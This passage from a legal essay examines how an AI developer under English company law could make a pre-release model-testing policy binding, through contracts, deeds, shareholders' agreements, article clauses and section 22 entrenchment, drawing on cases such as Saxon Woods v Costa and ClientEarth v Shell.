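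Whether the promise is certain enough to enforce depends on the drafting. The example company could promise not to release any model that scores above 60% on a named version of a hacking test until a named evaluator has delivered a written report. The contract should define "release", which might or might not include access for ten trusted customers or use by the company's own staff. It also needs a way to replace the evaluator. If the parties merely agree to agree on a new one, a court may find nothing to enforce. The company's policy requires only a report, so a customer who wants a good report has to ask for that.

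Directors can most easily show that the clause benefits the company if it matches what the other party needs. A hospital has an obvious reason to insist that the model it buys has been tested, but a less obvious reason to control what the company sells to everybody else. If the hospital refuses to sign a £5m contract without the wider promise, however, the directors can honestly treat that promise as necessary to win the contract, and they should record that they did.

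Duration is the weak point, because the clause normally ends with the contract, and the parties can end it sooner by agreement. So the choice of counterparty matters as much as the wording:

- A customer cares about safety while it uses the product, but may give up the clause for a discount.
- The venture investors may stay for a decade, but they stand to profit from an early release and could waive the clause just when it began to matter.
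- A public body has less to gain from a release. But ministers and budgets change, and public authorities have their own rule against fettering their discretion, so it may be unable to promise that it will never grant a waiver.

An easy way to strengthen the promise is to put the same clause in many contracts. If fifty customers have the clause, the company needs fifty waivers to remove it. The directors would have to be fairly sure they wanted this, since the clause would be just as hard to remove if the test turned out to be useless.

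### A deed in favour of the safety trustee

A deed is a formal document that can bind the person who makes it even if nobody gives anything in return. It must make clear on its face that it is a deed. A company can execute one through two directors, or one director and a witness. A deed would give the safety trustee, whose 1% never decides a vote, a right that does not depend on votes.

The company can make a deed alone, but that would be unwise. Section 173(2)(a) protects directors who follow "an agreement", and a court might decide that a one-sided promise is not an agreement, even if it is binding. The trustee should therefore sign too and promise something, such as to keep evaluators' reports confidential and answer any waiver request within 14 days. A real payment would be better, because English courts do not usually order a company to perform a promise it gave for nothing.

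The deed removes the need for consideration, but not the directors' duty under section 172. They still have to believe the promise will help the company, and they cannot point to £2m in cash as Fulham's directors could. They could tie the deed to another deal, for example if an insurer offers cheaper cover on condition that the deed is in place. Otherwise they will have to rely on less tangible benefits, such as easier recruitment, and explain them in the minutes. If the company were close to insolvency, the directors would find it hard to justify giving away the right to sell its best product.

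A deed raises the same certainty problems as a customer contract, but it can last much longer because it is not attached to a sale or an investment, so an outdated test is more dangerous. A five-year term would limit the damage, as would allowing the trustee to accept a better test instead.

If the trustee holds its rights under the deed on trust, the rule against fettering applies to the trustee too. It has to consider each request for a waiver when the company makes it. It therefore could not sell the investors its agreement in advance, or promise anyone that it would always refuse.

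## Can a shareholders' agreement settle what directors must aim for?

A shareholders' agreement may be able to settle what directors must aim for, but English law has not settled the point. Such an agreement is a contract among a company's shareholders, often joined by the company, and is separate from the articles. In 2025 the Court of Appeal held that a company and all its members had used one to define the "success" that section 172 requires directors to promote. The Supreme Court upheld the result in 2026, but on a different ground. The question matters to an AI developer because an ordinary contract only limits what the board may do, whereas an agreed definition of success would change what the directors have to pursue.

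### A promise to seek a sale by the end of 2019

Spring Media Investments was the holding company of a group that did creative work for fashion, beauty and luxury brands. Mark Loy had founded the business with two others in 1996. His plan to expand into New York needed outside money, and one of the investors, Francesco Costa, became chairman. Loy wanted an exit, and in May 2016 the company and all its shareholders signed an agreement to "work together in good faith towards an Exit", meaning a sale of the shares or the business, by 31 December 2019. If there was no sale by then, the board had to engage an investment bank to bring one about. The UK Supreme Court's *Statement of Facts & Issues* records that an earlier agreement, from 2013, had set a deadline of 30 June 2018, later moved to the end of 2018.

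In November 2018 the board hired the investment bank Jefferies and chose Costa to lead its dealings with the bank. Jefferies estimated that a deal would take ten weeks from launch to closing, but Costa thought the company would sell for much more if it waited. Jefferies never learned of the deadline. When other directors suggested speaking to the bank themselves, Costa responded with threats, and he let the board believe that the company was keeping its promise. In September 2019 an investment firm wrote that it valued the business at $110m, but the company did not consider the approach in good faith. The year ended without a sale, and then Covid devastated the business.

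Saxon Woods Investments held 22.33% of the shares for a trust that Loy had set up. It brought an unfair prejudice petition, which is a member's claim under section 994 that the company's affairs are run in a way that unfairly harms members. It wanted Costa to buy its shares at their pre-pandemic value.

### Three courts, two views of Costa's duty

The trial judge, Simon Gleeson, found in February 2024 that Costa had caused the company to break the agreement and that this was unfairly prejudicial. He refused to read in an exception for commercially reasonable delays. He also rejected the argument that directors who expected a better price in 2021 would breach their duties by selling in 2019. The Court of Appeal had refused to imply a similar exception in *Fulham v Cabra*.

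But the judge found no breach of section 172. He thought the only question was whether Costa honestly believed he was acting in the company's interests, and he found that Costa did. He summed up Costa's attitude to the other investors as "they will thank me in the long run". He therefore ordered Costa to buy the shares only if a second trial showed that the company would otherwise have received a final offer above $75m, net of debt, by the end of 2019.

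Both sides appealed. In *Saxon Woods Investments Limited v Francesco Costa* (2025), the Court of Appeal held, for two separate reasons, that Costa had breached section 172. First, he had deceived the board, which was dishonest by ordinary standards whatever he believed about the price. Second, he had knowingly worked against the aim set by the agreement (paragraphs 125 and 126).

The finding of breach changed the remedy. The judges said that if Costa had caused the breach of contract in good faith, an order resembling contract damages might have been appropriate. Because he had been disloyal, they dropped the condition that Saxon Woods prove a buyer would have come forward. He had gambled with other investors' property and could not complain about losing. He had to pay a full proportionate share of the company's market value on 31 December 2019, although he was neither a registered shareholder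 nor a party to the agreement.

Costa appealed again, arguing that the words "in good faith" in section 172 govern only what a director thinks and leave him free to choose his methods. The UK Supreme Court's *Saxon Woods Investments Limited and others (Respondents) v Costa (Appellant)* (2026) unanimously rejected that argument on 14 July 2026. Lord Briggs accepted that strict grammar might favour Costa, but he reasoned that judges had long applied an objective test to fiduciaries' conduct and that the statutory duties were meant to support a company's constitution. He also found it hard to believe that Parliament wanted to require directors to think in good faith but not to act in good faith.

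Courts will still respect a director's genuine business judgment. But a director who disagrees with the board's strategy must tell his colleagues, and may not secretly defeat it.

### Can the members define success?

Section 172 refers to the success of the company "for the benefit of its members as a whole". The Court of Appeal reasoned that the company and all its members had identified what those words meant for them while they were investors (paragraph 125). Success meant a sale on the best available terms by the deadline or very soon afterwards. The court added that Costa breached his duty by knowingly acting against the interests the investors had defined (paragraph 126). Lewis Silkin's *They will thank me in the long run* (2025) concludes that a director who knowingly causes a breach of such an agreement will probably also breach his duty to the company.

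The Supreme Court did not go that far. Costa did not have permission to appeal on this point, though both sides argued it, and Lord Briggs reached no concluded view. He explained that the result would be the same whether or not the Court of Appeal's second reason was correct (paragraph 63), but said he would not have found the question easy (paragraph 64). He reasoned that a contract with the shareholders could not "altogether close off any analysis by its directors" of whether to change course, even if the change meant breaking the contract. He added that later events might require the directors to reconsider, and the decision would then be for the board.

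Cleary Gottlieb's *Thinking Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) therefore treats it as undecided when causing a breach of contract is enough by itself to breach section 172. A High Court judge might still follow the Court of Appeal, but would have to address Lord Briggs's doubts.

The wording of section 172 supports the Court of Appeal's reasoning. If every member has signed a statement of what would benefit them, a director has little reason to prefer his own view of what would. He can still ask them to change the statement, as Costa could have asked the others to move the deadline again. The Court of Appeal also observed that a contract can limit or modify fiduciary duties, although it found nothing in this agreement that weakened the duty of good faith.

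Henderson (2026), in *Saxon Woods Investments Ltd v Costa*, suggests that the test under section 172 is now whether a director has respected the board's role and the objectives agreed by the shareholders. That seems to read too much into the Supreme Court's decision. Lord Briggs relied on Costa's deception of the board and left open whether the shareholders' objectives would have bound a director who acted openly.

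The remark in *Fulham* that a company is more than the sum of its members is a reason to doubt that a shareholders' agreement can settle what directors must aim for. If an AI developer has almost run out of money, its members can't excuse the directors from considering creditors by defining success as strict compliance with an expensive testing programme. The remark has less force when the company is solvent, because section 172 now ties success to the members' benefit, and the judges in *Fulham* were not interpreting those words.

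A better objection is that a company may sometimes do well to break a contract and pay damages. Lord Briggs quoted a Company Law Review report from 2000, which rejected an express duty of honesty for directors. One concern was that such a duty might stop them from terminating a contract when this served the company, which the report called "entirely proper in many cases". But the Court of Appeal's reasoning need not threaten ordinary contracts, because a supply contract is not evidence of what the members want.

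It is harder to decide what should happen when circumstances change after the members have agreed an aim. The members of Spring Media agreed theirs in 2016, without knowing what the market would look like three years later. If the pandemic had arrived in early 2019, a sale at a collapsed price could still have met the Court of Appeal's definition of success. A sensible compromise, which no court has adopted, would bind directors to the agreed aim while the company is solvent and the members have not changed it, but let the board decide openly that events have made the promise too costly to keep. Costa would still lose, because he was pursuing a different aim from the one agreed.

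Lord Briggs's remarks also affect the director who keeps a promise that has become harmful. If a contract with every shareholder does not settle what is best for the company, a contract with one customer can hardly do so. This supports the narrow reading of section 173(2), under which the exception for company agreements does not excuse a breach of section 172. It doesn't undermine *Fulham*, since a company that departs from its contract is still liable to the other party.

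### Russell v Northern Bank

Shareholders also have powers of their own, and different rules apply to promises about how they use them. The leading case is *Russell v Northern Bank Development Corp Ltd*, which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided in 1992. Four executives and a Northern Bank company held shares in Tyrone Brick Limited. The shareholders and Tyrone Brick agreed not to create further share capital. Such a promise protects small shareholders, whose percentage of the company falls if it issues new shares to others. Russell, one of the executives, tried to enforce the promise, but the court below held that it was an invalid attempt to fetter the company's statutory powers.

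In *Russell*, the House of Lords separated the company's promise from the shareholders' promises. Lord Jauncey held that the company could not contract out of its statutory power to increase its capital, but that the shareholders could validly promise one another how they would vote on an increase. Shareholders are not fiduciaries, and a share is generally the holder's own property, to use as he likes. The same distinction applies to changing the articles. According to Tax Journal, Lord Walker later cited *Russell* for the rule that a clause restricting the company's power to amend its articles is void, even in a shareholders' agreement.

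Jaffey, in *Restraining the Exercise of Corporate Statutory Powers*, argued that the two halves of the decision are inconsistent. If Parliament wanted every company to remain free to change, a voting agreement among all the shareholders defeats that purpose about as much as a promise by the company does. If Parliament only wanted to give companies a power they might otherwise have lacked, neither promise is objectionable.

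Jaffey preferred the second explanation, mainly because of the history. Before registered companies existed, businesses that operated under private deeds could agree whatever rules they liked for changing those deeds. The *Companies Act 1856*, which introduced the power to alter articles by special resolution, was meant to help such businesses, so it is odd to read it as removing a choice they already had. He also noted that lenders often want a promise that a company will not use one of its statutory powers. In his view, courts should ask whether the directors had authority to make that promise, as they would with any other contract.

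The older cases are less uniform than they appear from *Russell*. In some, the judges thought that a company that broke a promise not to alter its articles might have to pay damages, but they would not grant an injunction to stop the alteration. In *British Murac Syndicate v Alperton Rubber* (1915), however, the judge granted an injunction to protect a shareholder's right to appoint two directors. Jaffey explained the refusals by a narrower rule, that a company should not be able to contract out of the power to remove its directors.

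Jaffey's criticism is persuasive for lenders, but less so for promises among shareholders. He conceded in a footnote that a promise by the company effectively restricts future shareholders, whereas a voting pact restricts only those who signed it, but he argued that a pact obstructs change almost as well in a company with few, stable shareholders. That may be true of a brickworks, but an AI developer that needs more capital every year or two will keep gaining shareholders who have not signed the pact. Jaffey also accepted that a shareholder who wants different rights as a shareholder should generally get them through the articles, so his approach was consistent with the outcome in *Russell*.

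### The safety policy in the example company's agreement

Suppose the example company and all its members sign an agreement that contains its safety policy. The effect of each promise depends on who makes it:

| Promise | Made by | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Release no model above the threshold until the evaluator reports | Company | Valid if the directors honestly thought the promise good for the company when it signed |
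| Never alter the articles | Company | Does not stop the company from altering them |
| Vote against any resolution directing the board to release an untested model | Members | Binds the members who signed |
| Never vote to remove directors for following the policy | Members | Uncertain |
| Treat compliance with the policy as part of the company's success | Company and all members | Binds directors on the Court of Appeal's reasoning, which the Supreme Court left open |

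The members should promise to vote against a release, because a promise only not to vote for one would let them stay away from the meeting. If the founders did so and the investors had sold their shares to someone outside the agreement, the buyer alone would have enough votes to direct the board. The staff trust's trustees could safely make this promise only if their trust deed allowed it.

It is unclear whether the promise about removing directors is enforceable, because section 168 overrides an agreement between the company and a director but does not mention agreements among shareholders. Jaffey thought that a court reading an earlier version of the section literally might uphold an agreement among shareholders. But he thought courts had tended to let the power of removal override such agreements, and to protect the director in other ways, such as by ordering others to buy his shares.

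The agreement's greatest advantage is that changing a contract normally requires the consent of everyone who signed it, so even the safety trustee alone could stop the others from dropping the policy. The investors would probably ask for a clause allowing a large majority to amend the agreement, which would remove this veto.

Defining success will take more care. The clause in *Saxon Woods* concerned when the shareholders would get their money, which is an obvious benefit to them. A testing rule could look like just another restriction on the business, so the agreement should state that the members want the company to develop AI without releasing untested models, and that they accept lower returns as a result. The founders might sign that readily, but venture investors may be reluctant because they answer to their own backers.

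If a director then secretly cancelled an evaluation because he was sure that the model was safe, he would probably be in breach of section 172 under the Supreme Court's decision. So would a director who thought a model was dangerous and secretly slowed down its testing after the board had approved the release, since Costa's own tactic was concealed delay.

If the whole board openly decided to release the model without a report, whether the directors had breached section 172 would depend on the answer to the question Lord Briggs left open. The company would have broken its contract in any case, and the safety trustee could bring an unfair prejudice petition. In *Saxon Woods* the Court of Appeal held that losing the benefit of an agreed term can be prejudicial even without financial loss. But an order to buy out the trustee's shares would only give the trustee money for its 1%, and the model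 would stay on the market.

An agreement signed by every member may sometimes count as part of the constitution. Jaffey cites *Cane v Jones*, reported in 1980, for the argument that a unanimous shareholders' agreement can alter the articles. If it does, section 171 would require directors to follow the policy, and section 173(2)(b) would protect them when they did. Covington's *UK Supreme Court clarifies the standard of conduct required of directors* (2026) reads Lord Briggs as putting the constitution ahead of an individual director's judgment. However, the founders and investors can ordinarily alter the articles without anyone else's consent. The parties should therefore say whether they mean the policy to be a contract, part of the constitution or both. Canadian legislation avoids some of this uncertainty by giving unanimous shareholder agreements a special status.

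### When someone who has not signed buys shares

In *Welton v Saffery* (1897), Lord Davey said that a shareholders' agreement creates only personal obligations and does not bind people who later acquire the parties' shares, or new shareholders who have not agreed to it. The House of Lords approved his view in *Russell*.

If the investors sell their 45% to a fund that doesn't sign the agreement, the fund can vote for any release it likes. It cannot pass a resolution if the other members all vote against it. But if the founders sell it another 6%, it will hold 51% and can replace the board. The company will still be bound by its promise to the members who signed, though the new directors may decide to break it.

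The sale also weakens the argument about success. The Court of Appeal relied on an agreement among the company and *all* its members, and described the aim as theirs for as long as they were investors. Once a member with 45% of the votes rejects the definition, it is hard to say that the definition still expresses what benefits the members as a whole. The remaining members could argue that the fund knew about the agreement when it bought, but that situation did not arise in *Saxon Woods*.

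The fund might also complain that the others' voting pact is unfair to it. Jaffey thought this complaint would usually fail if the parties to the pact gained from it only as shareholders, but would be stronger if one of them had traded its vote for an outside benefit. A founder who signed in return for a personal consultancy contract would put the pact at risk.

The usual solution is a deed of adherence, by which a buyer joins the existing agreement. Each member promises not to transfer shares to anyone who refuses to sign one. A member who breaks that promise may owe damages, but by then the buyer may already be on the register. Model article 26 helps by allowing the directors to refuse to register a transfer. But they must use that power in good faith for the company's benefit, and directors who no longer supported the safety policy might choose to register the fund.

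New shares create the same problem and dilute the existing members. In August 2024, during the *Saxon Woods* litigation, Spring Media issued shares without Loy's participation, and his holding fell to 0.004%. The directors of a private company with one class of shares can generally issue more without asking the members, so a voting pact alone would not protect the safety trustee. The company could promise to issue shares only to people who sign the agreement, but *Russell* leaves some doubt about promises that limit a statutory power. A restriction in the articles avoids that doubt, because section 550 of the *Companies Act 2006* expressly subjects the directors' power to issue shares to any prohibition in the articles.

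## What can a safety clause in the articles require of directors?

A safety clause in the articles can forbid directors to release a model, or it can make safety one of the aims they must pursue. A prohibition is much firmer, because directors must obey it even if they honestly think it harms the company, whereas an aim leaves them to decide how much weight to give safety.

The articles also bind every member, unlike a shareholders' agreement, which binds only its parties. A fund that buys the investors' 45% therefore takes its shares subject to the clause even if it signs nothing. The members can still amend the articles, though they can make amendment harder.

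### Objects, powers and purposes

The oldest method is to restrict the company's objects, the activities it exists to carry on. Companies once had to state their objects, and Company Law Club's *What are a company's objects?* explains that anything a company did outside them was void at common law. Now, under section 31 of the *Companies Act 2006*, a company's objects are unrestricted unless its articles specifically restrict them. The example company's articles could state that its objects exclude releasing untested models.

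That restriction would not make a forbidden release void. Under sections 39 and 40 of the *Companies Act 2006*, limits in a company's constitution do not ordinarily affect outsiders who deal with the company in good faith. Outsiders need not check the articles, and knowing that the directors are exceeding their powers is not by itself bad faith. Teacher Stern's *Have faith! A High Court ruling on Directors' Authority* describes a case in which section 40 protected a person whom the directors had exceeded their powers by registering as a shareholder. If the example company's directors sell access to an untested model, the customer's contract will normally be valid.

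A restriction on the company's objects operates inside the company through section 171(a), which requires directors to follow the constitution. According to the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*, restricting the objects correspondingly restricts the directors' powers.

The members can get the same result more directly by limiting those powers. Article 3 of *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008* gives the directors their general authority "subject to the articles", so an article against releasing untested models removes their authority to release them. Such an article is also quicker to update, because a change to the objects takes effect only when the registrar enters it on the register. That could be too late if the members want to tighten a threshold the day before a release. The objects are a better place for a lasting limit on the business, such as a ban on building weapons.

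Section 171(a) is strict because, unlike section 172, it does not depend on what the director honestly thinks. A director who releases a model before the report arrives has broken the rule even if he is sure the model is safe.

The remaining method is to give the company a purpose other than its members' benefit, such as developing AI without serious harm to the public. Under section 172(2), directors must then act in the way they honestly think most likely to achieve that purpose. This has a clearer legal basis than the shareholders' agreement in *Saxon Woods*, because Parliament has expressly provided for companies with wider purposes, while the Supreme Court left open whether members can define the company's success by contract.

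A purpose clause protects a director who turns down £10m of sales for the sake of safety much better than it restrains one who wants the money, because the directors interpret the purpose. The *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* accept that any company can have "unselfish" objectives that prevail over its members' interests. But they leave each director to judge in good faith what the purposes are and, if the company also exists for its members, how far the other purposes take the place of the members' benefit.

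### Why the rule against fetters is not an obstacle

The articles could give an outside evaluator a veto over every release without directors breaching their duty to exercise independent judgment. Section 173(2)(b) exempts anything the constitution authorises from this duty. According to the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*, that can include subordinating the directors' powers to somebody else. A veto this wide might look like a surrender of the board's powers if it appeared only in a contract.

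The rule exists because whoever grants a discretion wants it used. The exception is consistent with that reason, because directors cannot give away a discretion to release untested models if the articles never gave them one.

Putthe restriction in the articles also simplifies the decision for a director who thinks it has become harmful. If the restriction is in a contract, she may have to consider whether the company would do better to break it and pay damages. The board does not have that choice if the restriction is in the articles. She can ask the members to change the clause, and section 172 may even require her to, but she has to follow it until they do.

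Under section 257 of the Act, in Part 10 (*A company's directors*), the constitution includes any resolution or other decision made in accordance with the constitution, as well as the articles. The government's note, *Section 257*, confirms that this wider meaning is relevant to sections 171 and 173.

Under model article 4, the members can direct the board by special resolution. If they direct it not to release a particular AI model, the directors must obey under section 171(a), and section 173(2)(b) protects them when they do. A direction needs the same 75% majority as amending the articles, but it lets the members deal with one AI model without redrafting them.

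The founders and investors could also use article 4 to direct a release. If the safety clause forbids that release, the two articles conflict, so the clause should expressly prevail over article 4. They would then have to alter the clause openly before they could direct the release.

Read literally, section 257 might even cover a board's own decision to adopt a safety policy, since the board makes that decision in accordance with the articles. But this would add little, because a later board decision to repeal the policy would have the same status.

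### Three drafts of the clause

The Chartered Governance Institute advises that companies can use their articles to go further than the statutory duties. Suppose the example company's members are choosing between these clauses:

- A flat prohibition: the directors must not release any model that scores above 60% on version 3 of a named hacking test until a named evaluator has delivered a written report on it.
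- An external standard: the directors must not release any model that fails to meet the release standard published by a named safety institute.
- A duty to have regard: when deciding whether to release a model, the directors must have regard to the risk of serious harm to the public.

The flat prohibition leaves the board no choice before the report arrives. After that, only the directors' general duties limit the board, because the clause, like the company's present policy, requires a report but not the evaluator's approval.

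A fixed threshold can become outdated in two ways. If ordinary chatbots all score 70% in two years' time, the company will need a report for every minor product. If models become dangerous in ways that the test does not measure, a harmful one could score 40% and need no report at all. Members will soon notice a threshold that is too low, because the extra reports cost them money. They have less reason to call a meeting about a test that misses the danger, because it costs them nothing until something goes wrong. Even if a meeting is called, either the founders or the investors can block the amendment.

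Specialists update the external standard. The board decides whether and when to release a compliant model, but it decides what compliance means only if the standard uses terms that need interpreting, such as "adequate".

The clause must say which version of the standard applies. Under *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008*, for example, undefined words generally have the meaning they had in the Companies Act when the articles became binding on the company. A safety standard fixed at that date would go out of date as fast as the flat prohibition. If the clause follows the standard "as amended from time to time", it stays current, but the members are trusting the institute not to weaken it. The institute could also close, so the clause should keep the last published version in force until the members choose a replacement.

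Updates to an outside standard probably do not alter the articles, and so do not need a special resolution, because the article itself does not change and the members accepted later versions when they adopted the article. Somebody could still argue that this lets an outsider alter the articles without a special resolution, so a cautious drafter would have the members approve any major new edition.

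The duty to have regard cannot become outdated in this way, because it contains no threshold. But it leaves the board free to release anything, and it adds little to section 172, which already requires directors to have regard to the company's impact on the community. The *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* warn that lip service is not enough, and that directors must use reasonable care in considering the listed factors. They also say that a director acting in good faith is not liable for a failure of process that would not have affected his decision. If a court read the clause this way, a director who had skipped the safety report could argue in defence that he would have released the model anyway.

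Such a clause would be more useful if it also required the directors to give written reasons. Model article 15 requires the company to keep a record of every board decision for at least 10 years, but the record need not explain the decision.

The best clause would probably combine a prohibition with a threshold that the board can tighten. The articles could ban the release of any model that scores above the threshold unless there is a report. The board could lower the threshold on its own but would need the safety trustee's written consent to raise it. Replacing the test should also need consent, because models score lower on a harder test, which has the same effect as raising the threshold. This would let the directors respond quickly to a new danger while preventing them from relaxing the rule on their own when the company's results are poor.

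### Climate duties in ClientEarth v Shell

In *ClientEarth v Shell Plc* (2023), Mr Justice Trower of the High Court considered whether directors' general duties contain specific rules about a particular risk. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity with 27 shares in Shell, asked for permission to bring a derivative claim on Shell's behalf against eleven directors over their climate strategy. The judge refused permission without a hearing in May 2023 and again after a hearing in July.

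ClientEarth argued that sections 172 and 174 gave rise to six narrower duties for the directors of a company such as Shell. These included duties to base judgments about climate risk on a reasonable consensus of scientific opinion, to give that risk appropriate weight, and to adopt strategies reasonably likely to meet Shell's targets. At the hearing ClientEarth reframed its argument, saying that because Shell's board had itself adopted a target of becoming a net zero business by 2050, the court could intervene in how the directors pursued the target even if it could not choose the target for them.

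Trower J disagreed. Directors must balance climate risk against everything else that affects the company, and he held that adopting a strategy "cannot change the nature of the underlying duties". The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer that publishes a safety policy and then pursues it half-heartedly.

He gave several reasons for leaving the strategy to the board. Directors decide how much weight to give each factor in section 172, and an honest decision does not breach that section merely because it is unreasonable. Under section 174, ClientEarth had to show that the directors' approach fell outside the range of decisions reasonably open to them. It had no expert evidence of this, and the evidence did not show a universally accepted method of reaching Shell's targets.

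ClientEarth wanted an order requiring the directors to adopt and implement a climate strategy that complied with their duties. The judge also thought this order too imprecise to enforce, because the court might have to keep settling disputes about whether Shell was complying. He said that the proper way to express a view of the directors' conduct was through a vote of the members. In 2022, 80% of members' votes had supported Shell's progress report on its strategy.

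### Would an express article change the answer?

ClientEarth relied on sections 172 and 174, not on a breach of Shell's articles. An express article would let a claimant rely on section 171(a) as well, but how much that helped would depend on the article's wording.

The flat prohibition removes most of the judge's difficulties. A court would ask what the model scored, whether the company had released it and whether the report had arrived. It would not have to weigh safety against sales, because the members did that when they adopted the clause. An order not to release the model before the report arrives is also precise, and the court would not have to supervise the rest of the company's business.

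The duty to have regard would change very little. It would add one more factor for the directors to consider, and Trower J's main point was that directors decide how to weigh such factors. The effect of an external standard would depend on its wording. If it lists the tests that a model must pass, a court can check the results, but if it requires "proportionate safeguards", the parties will soon be arguing about methods, much as ClientEarth and Shell did.

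This comparison relies on one High Court judge's decision at the permission stage, in a case about different duties. ClientEarth also failed for reasons that better drafting would not have fixed, including the judge's doubts about its motives, so a clear clause does not guarantee that anyone will be able to sue if directors breach it.

### Companies built around a purpose

A developer could instead choose a form of company designed for purposes other than profit. The usual British forms all leave the decision to release a dangerous model largely to the directors, so the developer would still need a safety clause.

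The members of a company limited by guarantee hold no shares, so nobody can gain control by buying them. Each member instead promises to pay a fixed sum, often £1, if the company is wound up. The company's purpose comes from its articles, not its legal form. Its directors owe the usual seven duties, and section 172(2) applies if the articles state a purpose beyond the members' benefit.

The purpose has more force if the company is also a charity. Its objects must be exclusively charitable, as the law firm Gaby Hardwicke notes. Section 42 of the *Companies Act 2006* also reduces outsiders' protection. A customer who knows the company is a charity can rely on sections 39 and 40 only if they paid full value and did not know that the constitution forbade the deal.

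However, a guarantee company has no shares to sell to venture investors. It could own an ordinary company that can sell shares, but that company's articles would need a safety clause for its own directors.

A community interest company (CIC) can have shares. Its directors have the same duties as other directors, according to guidance from the CIC Regulator. The company must satisfy the Regulator that a reasonable person might consider its activities to be for the community's benefit, and it reports each year on what it has done. According to *Community interest companies*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, an asset lock also prevents a CIC from transferring assets below market value, except for the community's benefit or to another body with an asset lock, and a cap limits dividends.

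These rules mainly control where the money goes. If a CIC gave the public free access to an untested medical model, a reasonable person might well think this benefited the community. The cap on dividends would also put off most venture investors, so the example company would give up much funding for little extra safety.

B Corp status is a private certification, not a type of company. B Lab's *United Kingdom* sets out the wording that a company limited by shares must add to its articles to be certified. Under this wording, the company's purposes are to promote its success for its members' benefit and to have a material positive impact on society and the environment "taken as a whole". Directors must act in the way they honestly consider most likely to achieve both purposes. The members adopt the wording by special resolution, according to *Wouldn't it B lovely*, a note by the law firm Stevens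 & Bolton. The company must also publish an annual report on its impact, according to another law firm, Travers Smith.

The wording helps directors who want to delay a profitable release, because B Lab does not treat shareholder value as the most important consideration. It does much less to stop directors who want to go ahead, because the test covers society and the environment as a whole. They could honestly decide that a model's benefits to medicine outweigh the help it gives to hackers.

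B Corp wording may also be hard to reconcile with a clause that puts public safety first. Travers Smith describes B Corp wording under which no stakeholder's interest takes precedence over the others. A flat prohibition is easier to combine with that wording, because it limits what the directors may do without ranking anybody's interests.

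## How firmly does section 22 entrench an article?

Under section 22 of the *Companies Act 2006*, a company can entrench a safety clause in its articles so that a 75% majority cannot change it without meeting a further condition, such as obtaining a guardian's consent. The members can still change the clause without meeting that condition if they all agree. Entrenchment therefore protects the clause only if at least one member would refuse, so it does not constrain a sole owner.

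### The old rule against unalterable articles

Section 21 allows a company to amend its articles by special resolution, a power that dates from the nineteenth century. In *Allen v Gold Reefs of West Africa* (1900), the Court of Appeal said that a company cannot give up this power, and Lindley MR said that an article removing it would be invalid because it would contradict the statute. A shareholder had died owing money on some of his shares, and the company altered its articles so that it could claim the debt against his fully paid shares. His executors objected. The court upheld the alteration, but said that members must use the power in good faith for the benefit of the company as a whole.

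The accountancy body ACCA notes that the common law rules on alterations still apply, so members must still act in good faith when they change the articles. This requirement gives an ordinary safety clause little protection, because members who repeal the clause may honestly think the company will do better without it, and judges seldom overrule such a view.

According to the government's notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, companies used to avoid the rule in *Allen* by putting a provision in their memorandum, a second constitutional document, and stating that the provision could not be altered. Section 22 replaced this practice, and companies formed under the Act cannot make an article permanent. Section 28 now treats provisions entrenched in an older company's memorandum as entrenched articles.

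### Section 22, subsection by subsection

Under subsection (1), the articles may allow "specified provisions" to be amended or repealed only under conditions or procedures "more restrictive" than those for a special resolution. *Entrenchment Provisions in Articles of Association*, a note by the law firm Myerson, gives the examples of a third party's consent and approval by a particular class of shareholder. A company could also require a 90% majority or a six-month delay.

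Companies use entrenchment to protect professional standards from changes by their shareholders. BIL's *Entrenched provisions of the Articles of Association* describes a higher education company that entrenched its rules on academic governance. One of these rules ensures that the board receives assurance from an academic committee that this governance is effective. An AI developer could entrench a rule about evaluators' reports in much the same way.

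Subsection (2), which is not in force, would allow a company to entrench an article only when the company is formed or with the agreement of all its members.

Under subsection (3)(a), entrenchment does not prevent an amendment that all the members agree to. Subsection (3)(b) makes the same exception for an order of a court or other authority that has power to alter the articles, and subsection (4) confirms that section 22 does not affect such powers. A court hearing an unfair prejudice petition under section 994 has this power. The investors might petition if the safety trustee refused to let the company replace a useless test. But section 994 concerns how the company's affairs are run, and that does not obviously include a member's refusal to consent.

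### What the public register shows

Under section 23, a company must notify the registrar of companies when its articles include a provision for entrenchment, whether from formation or later, and again when it removes the provision. These notices can help a customer or journalist find out whether a published safety commitment has any protection in the company's constitution.

If a company with entrenched articles amends any of its articles, section 24 requires it to send the registrar a statement of compliance along with the amended document. The statement certifies that the company followed its articles, including any provision for entrenchment. The government's notes to the *Companies Act 2006* explain that the two sections put the registrar and anyone searching the register on notice that special rules apply.

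The registrar does not investigate whether the safety trustee consented, because section 24 allows her to rely on the statement. Knowingly filing a false statement is an offence, which should discourage directors from inventing consent. But the company files these documents after the amendment, so a customer who watches the register may not learn that the safety clause has gone until after the company has released the model.

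### Why section 22(2) has not started

The legislation.gov.uk text of the *Companies Act 2006*, which includes changes up to 1 March 2025, marks section 22 as only "partly in force" and records no commencement after 1 October 2009. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Post-Legislative Assessment of the Companies Act 2006* (2012) says that ministers held back subsection (2). They could still bring it into force by order, without a new Act, so it is worth checking its status before drafting a safety clause.

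Ministers had ordered the whole section to start on 1 October 2009. Somebody then pointed out a problem with class rights, the rights attached to a particular class of shares. Articles often say that nobody may change these rights without the consent of the class. That is arguably a stricter condition than a special resolution, so it might count as a provision for entrenchment. Under subsection (2), a company would then need every member's agreement to introduce it. On 9 September, about three weeks before the start date, ministers made amending regulations, *The Companies Act 2006 and Limited Liability Partnerships (Transitional Provisions and Savings)* (2009), which kept subsection (2) out of force.

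Suppose the example company wants to raise money from a new fund, and the fund asks for shares with a guaranteed dividend and an article preventing any change to the dividend without its consent. If subsection (2) were in force and covered that article, any existing member could block the deal, even the safety trustee with its 1%.

Investors and their lawyers did not want to test the point in court. The BVCA (2012), which represents British private equity and venture capital firms, told the Cabinet Office that introducing subsection (2) as drafted would involve considerable costs, because companies might face litigation or adopt a practice that a court later found to be wrong. Two law society committees had rated the problem a high priority in 2010. The Department said in 2012 that it would consult further and make an announcement in due course.

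While subsection (2) is not in force, a company can add an entrenchment provision by special resolution under section 21. The founders and investors could therefore entrench the safety clause even if the staff trust and safety trustee voted against it. This helps a developer that adopts its policy late, when it has too many shareholders to collect a signature from each one.

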